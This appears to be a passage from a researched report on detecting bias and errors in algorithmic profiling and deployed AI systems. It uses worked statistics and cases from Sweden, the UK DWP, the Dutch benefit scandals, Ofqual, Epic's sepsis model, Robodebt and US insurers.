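| Innocent people | 76,000 | 19,000 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Flagged and had broken the rule | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged but innocent | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Share of innocent people investigated | 1.9% | 7.6% |

Handlers find that nine in ten flagged people in each group did nothing wrong. They see no sign in the files that the software treats B worse, yet an innocent person in B is four times as likely to be investigated as one in A. Even if more careful review cleared every innocent person, the last row would stay the same because it counts investigations, not refusals.

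The share of innocent people investigated in a group is:

f(1 − p) / (1 − b)

Here f is the share of the group that the software flags, p is the share of the flags that prove right, and b is the share of the group that broke the rule. Handlers can learn p from their daily work, and it is 10% in both groups. To learn f, which is 2% in A and 8% in B, they would also have to count the people whose files never reached them.

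A manager who does count will notice that the software flags people in B four times as often. In the example, people in B don't break the rule more often, but a real agency wouldn't know that, because it knows the results only for the people it chose to investigate. The higher flag rate alone doesn't prove unfairness, and the equal hit rates even seem to suggest that people in B break the rule more often.

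### How past choices shape the evidence

In bail cases, a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes aren't a random sample of all defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty. Similarly, a benefits agency doesn't know whether the claims it never checked were correct.

The gap affects the software from the start. Suppose that before the agency had any software, its investigators checked 1,600 people in A and 2,000 in B, and found that 5% of each group had broken the rule. The agency's records then contain 80 known rule-breakers among 80,000 people in A and 100 among 20,000 in B. A developer who treats everyone else as honest will train the software to rate B as five times as risky. The software will send more investigators to B, they will find more rule-breakers there,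 and the developer will train the next version on their results.

Training the software only on people whom investigators checked would solve the problem in this example, but not if the investigators chose whom to check for reasons they didn't record. They might have checked people in A only after a tip-off, and found that 20% had broken the rule, while checking people in B routinely. The records would then make A look four times as risky as B. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. An audit that uses the same records has the same weakness. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one.

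Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. This fails if investigators never checked some kinds of people, because the sample has nobody of those kinds to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such gaps are common, since people whose cases look obvious to the experts never enter the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for measuring accuracy and fairness under these conditions. When decision-makers act on information that nobody recorded, the methods can only narrow the answer to a range.

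The agency can still use simple counts to estimate the share of innocent people investigated in each group. If between 1% and 20% of each group broke the rule, the formula gives 1.8% to 2.3% for A and 7.3% to 9% for B. So the agency can be confident that innocent people in B are more likely to be investigated, but it can't tell whether more rule-breaking in B explains the extra flags.

### What a random control sample costs

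To find out, the agency has to check people whom neither the software nor an investigator picked. If it draws 1,000 people at random from each group, it should find about 50 rule-breakers in each, which would put each group's true rate between 3.8% and 6.5%. Samples of this size would usually reveal a difference as large as that between 5% and 8%. To tell 5% from 6%, the agency would need about 8,000 people from each group.

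At 48 minutes per claim, checking 2,000 people takes 1,600 hours, or €64,000 at €40 an hour. The burden on claimants is larger. About 1,900 innocent people would be checked purely by chance, on top of the 2,880 whom the software flags. The agency can ease this burden by paying claimants as usual during the check and by looking up tax records before asking for documents.

Some agencies already pay much of this cost for another purpose. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) samples benefit payments every year to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), 91% of DWP's benefit spending in 2025–26 was subject to sampling. An agency with a sample like that could run its profiling software on the sampled cases and compare the scores with what the checks found. However, the sample may contain too few people from small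 groups, because it is designed to estimate sums of money.

If the handlers who check a control sample judge people in B more harshly, they will find more rule-breaking in B even though the sample is random. The agency should therefore hide from handlers which cases are controls, and have someone decide some of the files again with names and birthplaces removed.

### Sweden's evidence from random checks

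Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, checked some people at random, and the results contradicted its defence of the software it used to choose whom to investigate. The agency introduced this machine learning software in 2013, and one model scored parents who claimed money for days off work with a sick child. In 2018 ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding.

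Journalists later obtained ISF's data. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* covers 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had selected the other 1,047 at random. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes in their applications than men, but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select women. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those with a Swedish background.

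The model's flags were also 1.2 times as likely to be right for people with a foreign background as for others. An investigator who kept a tally of which flags were right would therefore have thought the model worked especially well for this group, and would have had no reason to complain.

The analysis is limited by its old data, and the journalists had to use the random sample to estimate the size of each group among 977,730 applicants. They couldn't study combined groups such as women with a foreign background, and they couldn't explain the disparities without access to the model.

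The agency didn't dispute the calculations, but replied that a wrong selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Even if the investigator decides every case correctly, people have still been selected unequally for investigation. The agency had also designed its own fairness test. According to Lighthouse Reports, the test's limits were so loose that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass the first step.

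The model stayed in use for seven years after ISF's finding. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cites the journalists' article from November 2024. The agency using the model stopped doing so that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) then closed the case in November because there was no longer anything to inspect, so nobody has ruled on whether the model was lawful.

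The agency said it had suspended the model to check whether it complied with the AI Act. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency had no plans to resume using it, partly because employers now send the agency absence records. Those records can show whether a parent went to work on the day in question, while the model could only estimate how much the parent resembled people who had made mistakes before.

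Swedish agencies still rarely look for such patterns. The Swedish government's *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026) reproduces a national audit office report on seven agencies, including the police, the tax agency and Försäkringskassan. Most of the agencies review the quality of their decisions, but the auditors thought these reviews were unlikely to detect ethnic discrimination unless someone had openly expressed prejudice in writing. The reviews didn't compare outcomes or waiting times across groups. The tax agency, for example, found no biased language or treatment in the roughly 1,000 cases it reviewed, but this doesn't show whether it refused some groups more often.

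Complaints hadn't filled the gap. In 2024 Swedish customs made nearly 100,000 physical checks and received 12 complaints about discrimination by ethnicity or age. Travellers who are stopped can't know how often customs officers stop other people. Several agencies told the auditors they weren't sure which personal data they could legally use to look for discrimination. In August 2026 the government accepted the criticism and asked the Equality Ombudsman to help the agencies with methods, with a final report due by March 2028.

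### The UK's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment. Since 2021, DWP has used a model to score these requests for fraud risk. An employee decides every request that the model rates as high-risk.

DWP takes more care over this review than most of the institutions described so far. According to its official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, employees receive a mix of high-risk requests and control cases. They don't see the score, and nobody tells them that a request came from the model. This should protect them from automation bias, but it can't correct inequality in whom the model refers.

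DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July, compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often the employee then refused the advance. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups had equal rates.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Rate of correct referral |
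|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who didn't | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for nationality closely resemble the worked example. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were correct about equally often for both groups. Since most requests are honest, the model must also have referred honest non-UK nationals roughly twice as often as honest UK nationals.

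DWP regards a result as good if both rates move in the same direction. The figures for couples show that this test is too weak. If the model referred 200 of every 10,000 single claimants and was right about 40 of them, it would refer 166 of every 10,000 couples and be right about eight. It would wrongly refer almost as many couples as single people (158 compared with 160), but the department would find only a fifth as much fraud among couples. DWP counted this as a sign that the model was working effectively. It did accept that the results for nationality and some age groups were inconsistent, and promised to retrain the model.

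Retraining could repeat the selection effect. The model is trained on the outcomes of past requests, and if most of these are requests that an earlier version referred, the new version will reproduce that version's pattern of referrals. The control cases could help, because they include requests that the model rated as low-risk.

They could also show whether fraud really is more common among non-UK nationals. So far DWP has published only one figure from them, that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. DWP writes that it combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", but if half the sample had been high-risk, the ratio couldn't have exceeded 2. Presumably DWP sampled the same fraction of each kind or weighted the results.

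DWP could measure results for only one legally protected characteristic, age. It analyses responses to its equality questionnaire only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants gave usable answers, and too few of the claimants the model referred had done so. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

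DWP knew about disparities well before it published them. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that early evidence of bias towards older claimants had led to weekly fairness checks. An internal analysis in February 2024 found significant disparities for every protected characteristic it covered. The public learned of the analysis only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. According to the charity's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the annual report had said only that the analysis's results didn't present any immediate concerns.

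Outside scrutiny has also sometimes overlooked the main problem. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and decided in August 2026 to take no further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the department had shown the IMA that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. But leaving nationality out doesn't prevent bias, as Amsterdam learned from Smart Check. The disparity in DWP's own figures remains, although the IMA's finding rules out one cause of it.

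### Two Dutch scandals

In the Netherlands, officials and judges examined individual cases for years while a pattern of discrimination continued. From 2013, the tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a self-learning model whose inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without any information about why the model had scored them highly.

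The model was only one part of the scandal. The authority also demanded that parents repay the whole benefit over small errors, and treated some groups of parents as fraudsters. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one of these groups and should compensate the parents. The national ombudsman criticised the authority publicly that August. But the highest administrative court kept upholding the strict repayment rule in individual appeals until October 2019.

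These warnings were about particular families, and none measured how the model treated applicants as a whole. The Dutch data protection authority found in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The second case concerns DUO, the agency that pays student grants. DUO gave more money to students who lived away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile considered the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home, but used no data on nationality or origin. Vocational students and those who lived near their parents received higher risk scores. Investigators then visited the address and sometimes questioned the neighbours, so a person gathered evidence in each case.

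In June 2023 journalists reported that in several hundred cases that had reached lawyers, almost all the students had a migration background. This was alarming but hard to interpret, because students who go to a lawyer aren't a random sample of those DUO accused. In 2024 the national statistics office supplied figures on the origins of whole groups of students, which confirmed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background more often. The minister apologised in March, and in November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

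DUO could do this analysis without knowing any individual student's origin, by giving the statistics office a list of the students it had selected and receiving only totals for each group. Swedish agencies that are unsure about the law, and a British department with too few completed questionnaires, might be able to use a similar arrangement. DUO could probably have asked for such figures years earlier, but its checks were about whether a student lived at an address, and nobody involved had the task of asking who was being checked.

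### A fair average and a wrong grade

Statistics about groups can also look acceptable when a method is wrong for a particular person. This happened in England in 2020, when school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, a model calculated how many of each grade the school should receive, based mainly on the school's results in earlier years, and assigned them in rank order. It did not use the teachers' proposed grades for these classes.

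The model kept national results close to those of previous years, and Ofqual's analysis found no general bias against poorer pupils or ethnic minorities. But the model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in chemistry for three years, this year's best pupil had little chance of getting it, however good she was. At another school, the best pupil might be weaker than those of previous years and get too high a grade. These two errors cancel out in the national figures, but the pupil whose grade is too low can still lose a university place.

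Pupils couldn't appeal against their teachers' ranking, and schools could challenge results only on narrow grounds. Four days after the A-level results came out, the government dropped the model and let pupils have the teachers' grade if it was higher. That raised grades sharply across the country because teachers had been generous on average.

A reviewer with the pupil's mock exam and coursework could have found the error in her grade, just as a benefits handler can find that a flagged claim is sound. Comparing groups finds a different kind of fault, so it can't replace reviewing individual cases. An institution that profiles people has to look for both kinds.

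### When the score is the decision

Ofqual maintained that its model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. DWP and Försäkringskassan also point to the person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice has made this argument harder to defend when that person relies heavily on a score.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

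The court disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and it noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency that had calculated it wouldn't have to explain it. Such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

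Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public body later that month. The case concerned software that estimated unemployed people's chances of finding work. Advisers used the estimates to decide what help to offer. A lower court had accepted the system because the advisers had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the test was how strongly the estimate determined what the advisers did.

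In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU court ruled on what institutions must tell people about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

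These rulings apply less clearly to a flag that only starts an investigation. In the worked example, handlers clear 90% of flagged people, so their final decisions don't draw strongly on the flag. The decision to investigate does draw strongly on it, because the software alone makes that decision. A claimant could argue that going weeks without sickness benefit is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but the SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle this. UK courts may take the EU court's newer rulings into account but aren't bound by them.

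Even a full explanation would do little to reveal discrimination. An innocent person in group B might learn that the software flagged her because she had changed address twice and had three employers in a year. That explanation sounds reasonable and may be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her that the software flags innocent people in her group four times as often as others. A right to see group figures would help her detect this more than a right to an explanation of her own case.

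### Whether to watch the profiling or stop it

DWP argues that it should keep using its model because the model lets most people avoid a check. Without it, the department writes, it might have to ask every applicant for evidence before paying an advance. Campaigners at Amnesty International want such profiling to end. They argue that people an agency flags are under suspicion from the start, and that those flagged by mistake can face delays and legal hurdles in getting money they are entitled to.

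The agency in the worked example has at least three ways to choose 3,200 people for investigation. It could keep the software as it is, select people at random, or move 960 flags from group B to group A so that it flags 3.2% of each group. The table is based on the assumption that 7% of the 960 least certain flags in B are right, and that 6% of flags on the next 960 people in A would be right.

| Method | Rule-breakers found | Innocent people investigated in A | Innocent people investigated in B |
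|---|---|---|---|
| Software unchanged | 320 | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| 960 flags moved from B to A | About 310 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Random selection | 160 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

On these figures, the agency could remove almost all of the disparity and miss about ten rule-breakers, so it would be hard to defend leaving the software unchanged. But if only 1% of the extra flags in A were right, the agency would find about 263 rule-breakers instead of 320, and the choice would be harder. The agency can't tell which is the case from the average hit rate of 10%. To find out, it has to check a random sample of people in A whose scores fall just short of a flag, and compare them with the people in B who only just received one.

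The institution might not be allowed to set a different threshold for each ethnic group or nationality, because that could itself be unlawful discrimination. It would then have to retrain the software or remove some of the information the software uses, and measure the results again.

The harm each wrong flag causes matters as much as the number of wrong flags. DWP reports that honest people whom its model refers wait a median of one day longer for their advance. In the Dutch childcare scandal, families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. An agency might tolerate a disparity in the first case while it retrains the model, but the same disparity in the second case would be a reason to stop using the model at once.

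The gains can also be small. DWP's permanent secretary told MPs in December 2025 that the model had directly saved the department less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. That is at most about £700 per refused request. A researcher at the Public Law Project, speaking to Trendall, questioned whether the tool is proportionate given these figures. DWP replies that its other controls have prevented much more fraud, but that is a weak argument for keeping this model.

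An agency that stops using a model may go back to choosing people by instinct, which has its own risks. The Swedish auditors found that handlers at one agency tended to assume people with foreign-sounding names didn't speak Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. Random selection avoids this problem, and so does direct evidence such as the employers' absence records, if the records are accurate and cover everyone equally well.

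Statistical oversight is enough only where an agency can measure the burden on each group, a wrong flag does little harm, and someone has the authority to change or stop the model. An agency that can't obtain group figures, even through a statistics office, can't show that its profiling is fair and should not use it to delay or withdraw money people live on. The case for ending profiling is also strong where checking the person's own records would work nearly as well.

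For the DWP model, the public figures don't yet answer the question. The department would need to publish how many honest people the model refers in each group, how often the control cases from each group prove fraudulent, and how much fraud its other checks would catch without the model. It already collects control cases, so it could begin with the comparison by nationality.

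## Do institutions notice faults once a system is in use?

DWP collects control cases, so it could find a fault in its model if it looked. Many institutions collect no comparable data, and others leave a system running for years after a clear warning.

A system can go wrong after launch because drift makes it less accurate or because staff start using it in a way nobody tested. For example, busy handlers may stop opening the medical reports that an exempt tool summarises. Counting how often they open the reports would reveal this, but an accuracy figure wouldn't. Errors can also fall mainly on one small group, such as seasonal workers, while the overall error rate stays low.

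An institution can learn of such faults from measured outcomes, rechecked files or complaints. Outcomes are the best evidence when they arrive soon and don't depend on the system. A hospital, for example, can see that its software made a mistake when a patient rated safe falls ill two days later. A benefits office seldom sees a later event that shows it wrongly refused a claimant, so it has to pay someone to reopen files or wait for the claimant to object. Automated monitoring doesn't solve this problem, because software can't calculate an error rate until someone has established the right answers.

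### How much a clean sample proves

Imagine that a team at the benefits office draws 300 decided claims at random, works through them again and finds no mistakes. The manager may be tempted to report an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 files contain no error is:

(1 − p)^300

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about 5%. The office can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out 0.5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If n files show no error, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

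The same sample proves much less about a small group. If seasonal workers make up 2% of claims, only about six of the 300 files will be theirs. Even if the office decides one in ten of their claims wrongly, six files will contain no error about half the time (0.9^6 is 0.53).

| Fault | Chance that the sample shows no error |
|---|---|
| 1% of all decisions are wrong | 5% |
| 0.5% of all decisions are wrong | 22% |
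| 10% of decisions are wrong in a group that makes up 2% of claims | 55% |
| 2% of all decisions are wrong, but only since October, and the office checks 25 files a month | 22% by the end of December |

The third row is slightly above one half because the number of seasonal workers in the sample varies. In the last row, an office that decides 600 claims a month would have made about 36 wrong decisions by the end of the year and would still have a one in five chance of having seen none of them.

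Finding errors that affect small groups by enlarging a random sample takes a lot of staff time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seasonal workers' errors, the office would need to review about 1,500 files, which would take 1,200 hours at 48 minutes each. It could get the same chance from 29 files drawn only from seasonal workers, in about 23 hours, but it would have to suspect a problem with that group already. An office can divide its claimants into hundreds of small groups and can't sample them all, so it needs complaints to work out where to look.

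All this assumes that the person who checks a file recognises an error. If checkers miss half the errors, 300 clean files show only that the true error rate is below about 2%. If the mistake is in the data and the checkers see only the same data, they may miss every error, and even 3,000 clean files would prove very little.

### A sepsis alarm and the patients it missed

Hospitals can measure outcomes more easily than benefits offices can. Sepsis, for example, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, leaves evidence in laboratory results and prescriptions. In 2018, Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

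*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, describes this result as far below the advertised performance.

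At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients had sepsis. Its alerts also rarely gave clinicians new information, since only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Staff who used the model could easily have overlooked the misses. A nurse notices a false alarm because it interrupts her work, but a sepsis patient without an alert looks like any other sepsis patient. To count the misses, someone has to list every patient who had sepsis and look up what the model predicted for each one, and the Michigan hospital had researchers who could do this.

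The same hospital had dealt with false alarms much faster. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off in April 2020, when Covid-19 patients were setting off many false alerts. This was drift, because within weeks fever had become a much weaker sign of bacterial infection. Clinicians had good reason to complain about the alerts, and the committee had the authority to stop the model.

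Results from one hospital may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with scores from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital where the model scored 0.83 could reasonably have kept it, but only if the hospital knew that score.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site, but it still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

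That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, although each site had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the screen would not have shown that it was missing the rest.

Even here, the outcome isn't fully independent of the software. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. A false alarm could then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones after the new version arrived. This offers some reassurance, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the earlier rates may have been affected too.

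Michigan had evidently turned the old model back on, and used it until late 2024. Across the country, more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the critical test. A published finding about a well-known product wasn't enough to make every customer replace it, even when the supplier had a better version. Continued use doesn't prove negligence, since a hospital might keep a weak alarm as an extra check on its clinicians.

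### How many hospitals check

One of the first national analyses, a January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, found that 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had checked them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. Local checks were more common at hospitals that had high profit margins, belonged to a larger group or built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Poorer hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, so they have the most need to test them on their own patients, but they have the fewest people who could do it.

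*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report on the same survey, separates hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few. In 2023, 63% checked all or most models for accuracy and another 17% checked some. The 61% in the earlier study probably corresponds roughly to the first group. The report also adds results for 2024, when the survey first asked about monitoring after launch.

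| Share of hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | Some or a few | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Checked for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitored or evaluated after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most models for bias had risen from 44% a year earlier, which is a good trend. The last column is more worrying, because 18% of hospitals didn't know whether they monitored their models, while only about 3% can have answered that they did no monitoring. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a warning from the monitoring seems unlikely to reach someone who could act on it.

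About half of the hospitals answered the survey, and they described their own work, so "evaluated" could mean a careful study like Michigan's or a brief look at the supplier's slides. A smaller 2026 survey by the hospital group UPMC and the firm KLAS Research covered 25 executives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026) reports that 92% of the health systems in that survey (23 executives) test outside AI tools before using them, with methods that range from formal protocols to small informal pilots. Only 44% had a dedicated place to run such tests.

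Meanwhile, hospitals have much more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, each for about nine purposes. The share using generative AI, which produces text, rose from 32% to 77% in a year, and its most common use was writing up conversations between clinicians and patients.

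The national figures on monitoring cover only predictive models. A sepsis score can eventually be checked against what happened to the patient, but no laboratory result will reveal that an AI-written visit note left out an allergy, invented a symptom or attributed a remark to the wrong person. To find these errors, a hospital depends mostly on checking a sample of files and on staff reporting what they notice. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, describes a patient-safety organisation's reporting network that began accepting AI errors in August. Pooling reports makes sense because an error that looks like chance at one hospital suggests a software fault when it recurs at thirty.

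*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review, found that 16 of 19 proposed frameworks for governing medical AI call for hospitals to monitor it.

### What tribunals and staff said about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme drew many warnings. The software was simple and used no AI. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

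Someone might have earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed and on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. The scheme would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat her as having had undeclared income while on benefit. She would have to prove otherwise, and if she couldn't find payslips from several years before, she would receive a debt notice. The method worked only for people with steady earnings, but people whose earnings vary are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

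Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debt reviews, wrote to the head of the department that ran the scheme, explaining that the scheme was raising debts people didn't owe. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in one person's case that an average couldn't prove a debt, and that the department was responsible for proving it. Other rulings followed. By then newspapers had published many similar stories.

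The department accepted rulings like Carney's in the individual cases and continued to use averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's upper level, although an appeal would have produced a public decision on whether the method was lawful. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions on social security, so the next person with the same kind of debt couldn't learn that somebody had already won. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft.

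Two lawsuits that a legal aid body brought in 2019 finally ended the practice. The department reduced the first claimant's debt to zero after she sued, so her case couldn't settle whether the practice was lawful. In the second, the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt had no legal basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

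If the department had recorded the reason for every debt that a tribunal cancelled, averaging would have stood out within months. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of the departments' senior lawyers. But several sources had already warned senior people about averaging in writing. Those senior people had also promised the government more than a billion dollars in savings, and no one who raised concerns had the power to stop the scheme. A count of cancelled debts might have been set aside, as the draft legal advice was.

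### Refusals that nobody appeals

Another difficulty is that most people never complain, as refusals by American health insurers show. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that in 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that the US government funds mainly for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

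These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part, and they set only very wide limits on the error rate. About 374,000 refusals went to appeal, and about 306,000 of those were reversed. If every appeal reached the right answer, between 10% and 98% of all refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the 2.8 million that nobody appealed were also wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case and a helpful doctor, so the true rate should be well below 98%. Some reversals also relied on documents that arrived late, which the insurer couldn't have considered the first time.

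A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how easily people misread such numbers. In 2023, families sued over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They argued that it has a 90% error rate because insurers reverse about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. Whatever the court decides about that, the 90% describes only the few refusals that patients appealed and can't be applied to the rest.

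It is still a strong reason to investigate. An insurer could sample 300 refusals that nobody appealed and have independent doctors decide them again. If 60 of them (one in five) were wrong, the same rate across all the insurers would mean about 560,000 wrong refusals that no patient had challenged. Reviewing 300 files is little work compared with a problem of that size.

Some warnings appear in an institution's own records, whether or not anyone appeals. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Patients' needs can hardly have changed that much in two years, so an insurer tracking its refusal rate would want to find out what caused the rise. The rise alone doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. Cigna's review times of about a second were a similar warning,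 which the company could have found in its own logs.

### Approved once, active every day

Many public bodies scrutinize AI systems mostly before launch. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials said that experts in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility can veto a project but get involved only when a project team comes to them, typically about a new project, kind of data, stage of testing or feature. After approval, the agencies generally didn't treat oversight as a continuing task.

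That list doesn't include a falling accuracy rate, or an update in which the supplier replaces the underlying model but keeps the same features. The benefits office could therefore have valid approvals from all its experts for software that now behaves quite differently from the version they examined.

Schmitz and colleagues focused mainly on AI agents, systems built on language models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that answers 400 letters a day will answer about 100,000 between annual approvals. The experts can't check every answer, so Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use an agent to do most of the monitoring, with some central coordination. Their interviews show why this will be hard. The officials said that staff outside the digital units have few technical skills and heavy workloads, and see overseeing imperfect tools as one more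 burden. Some project teams also trimmed their plans before showing them to the experts, to avoid a dispute.

Six interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The officials all came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, and they are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Only one of the officials knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

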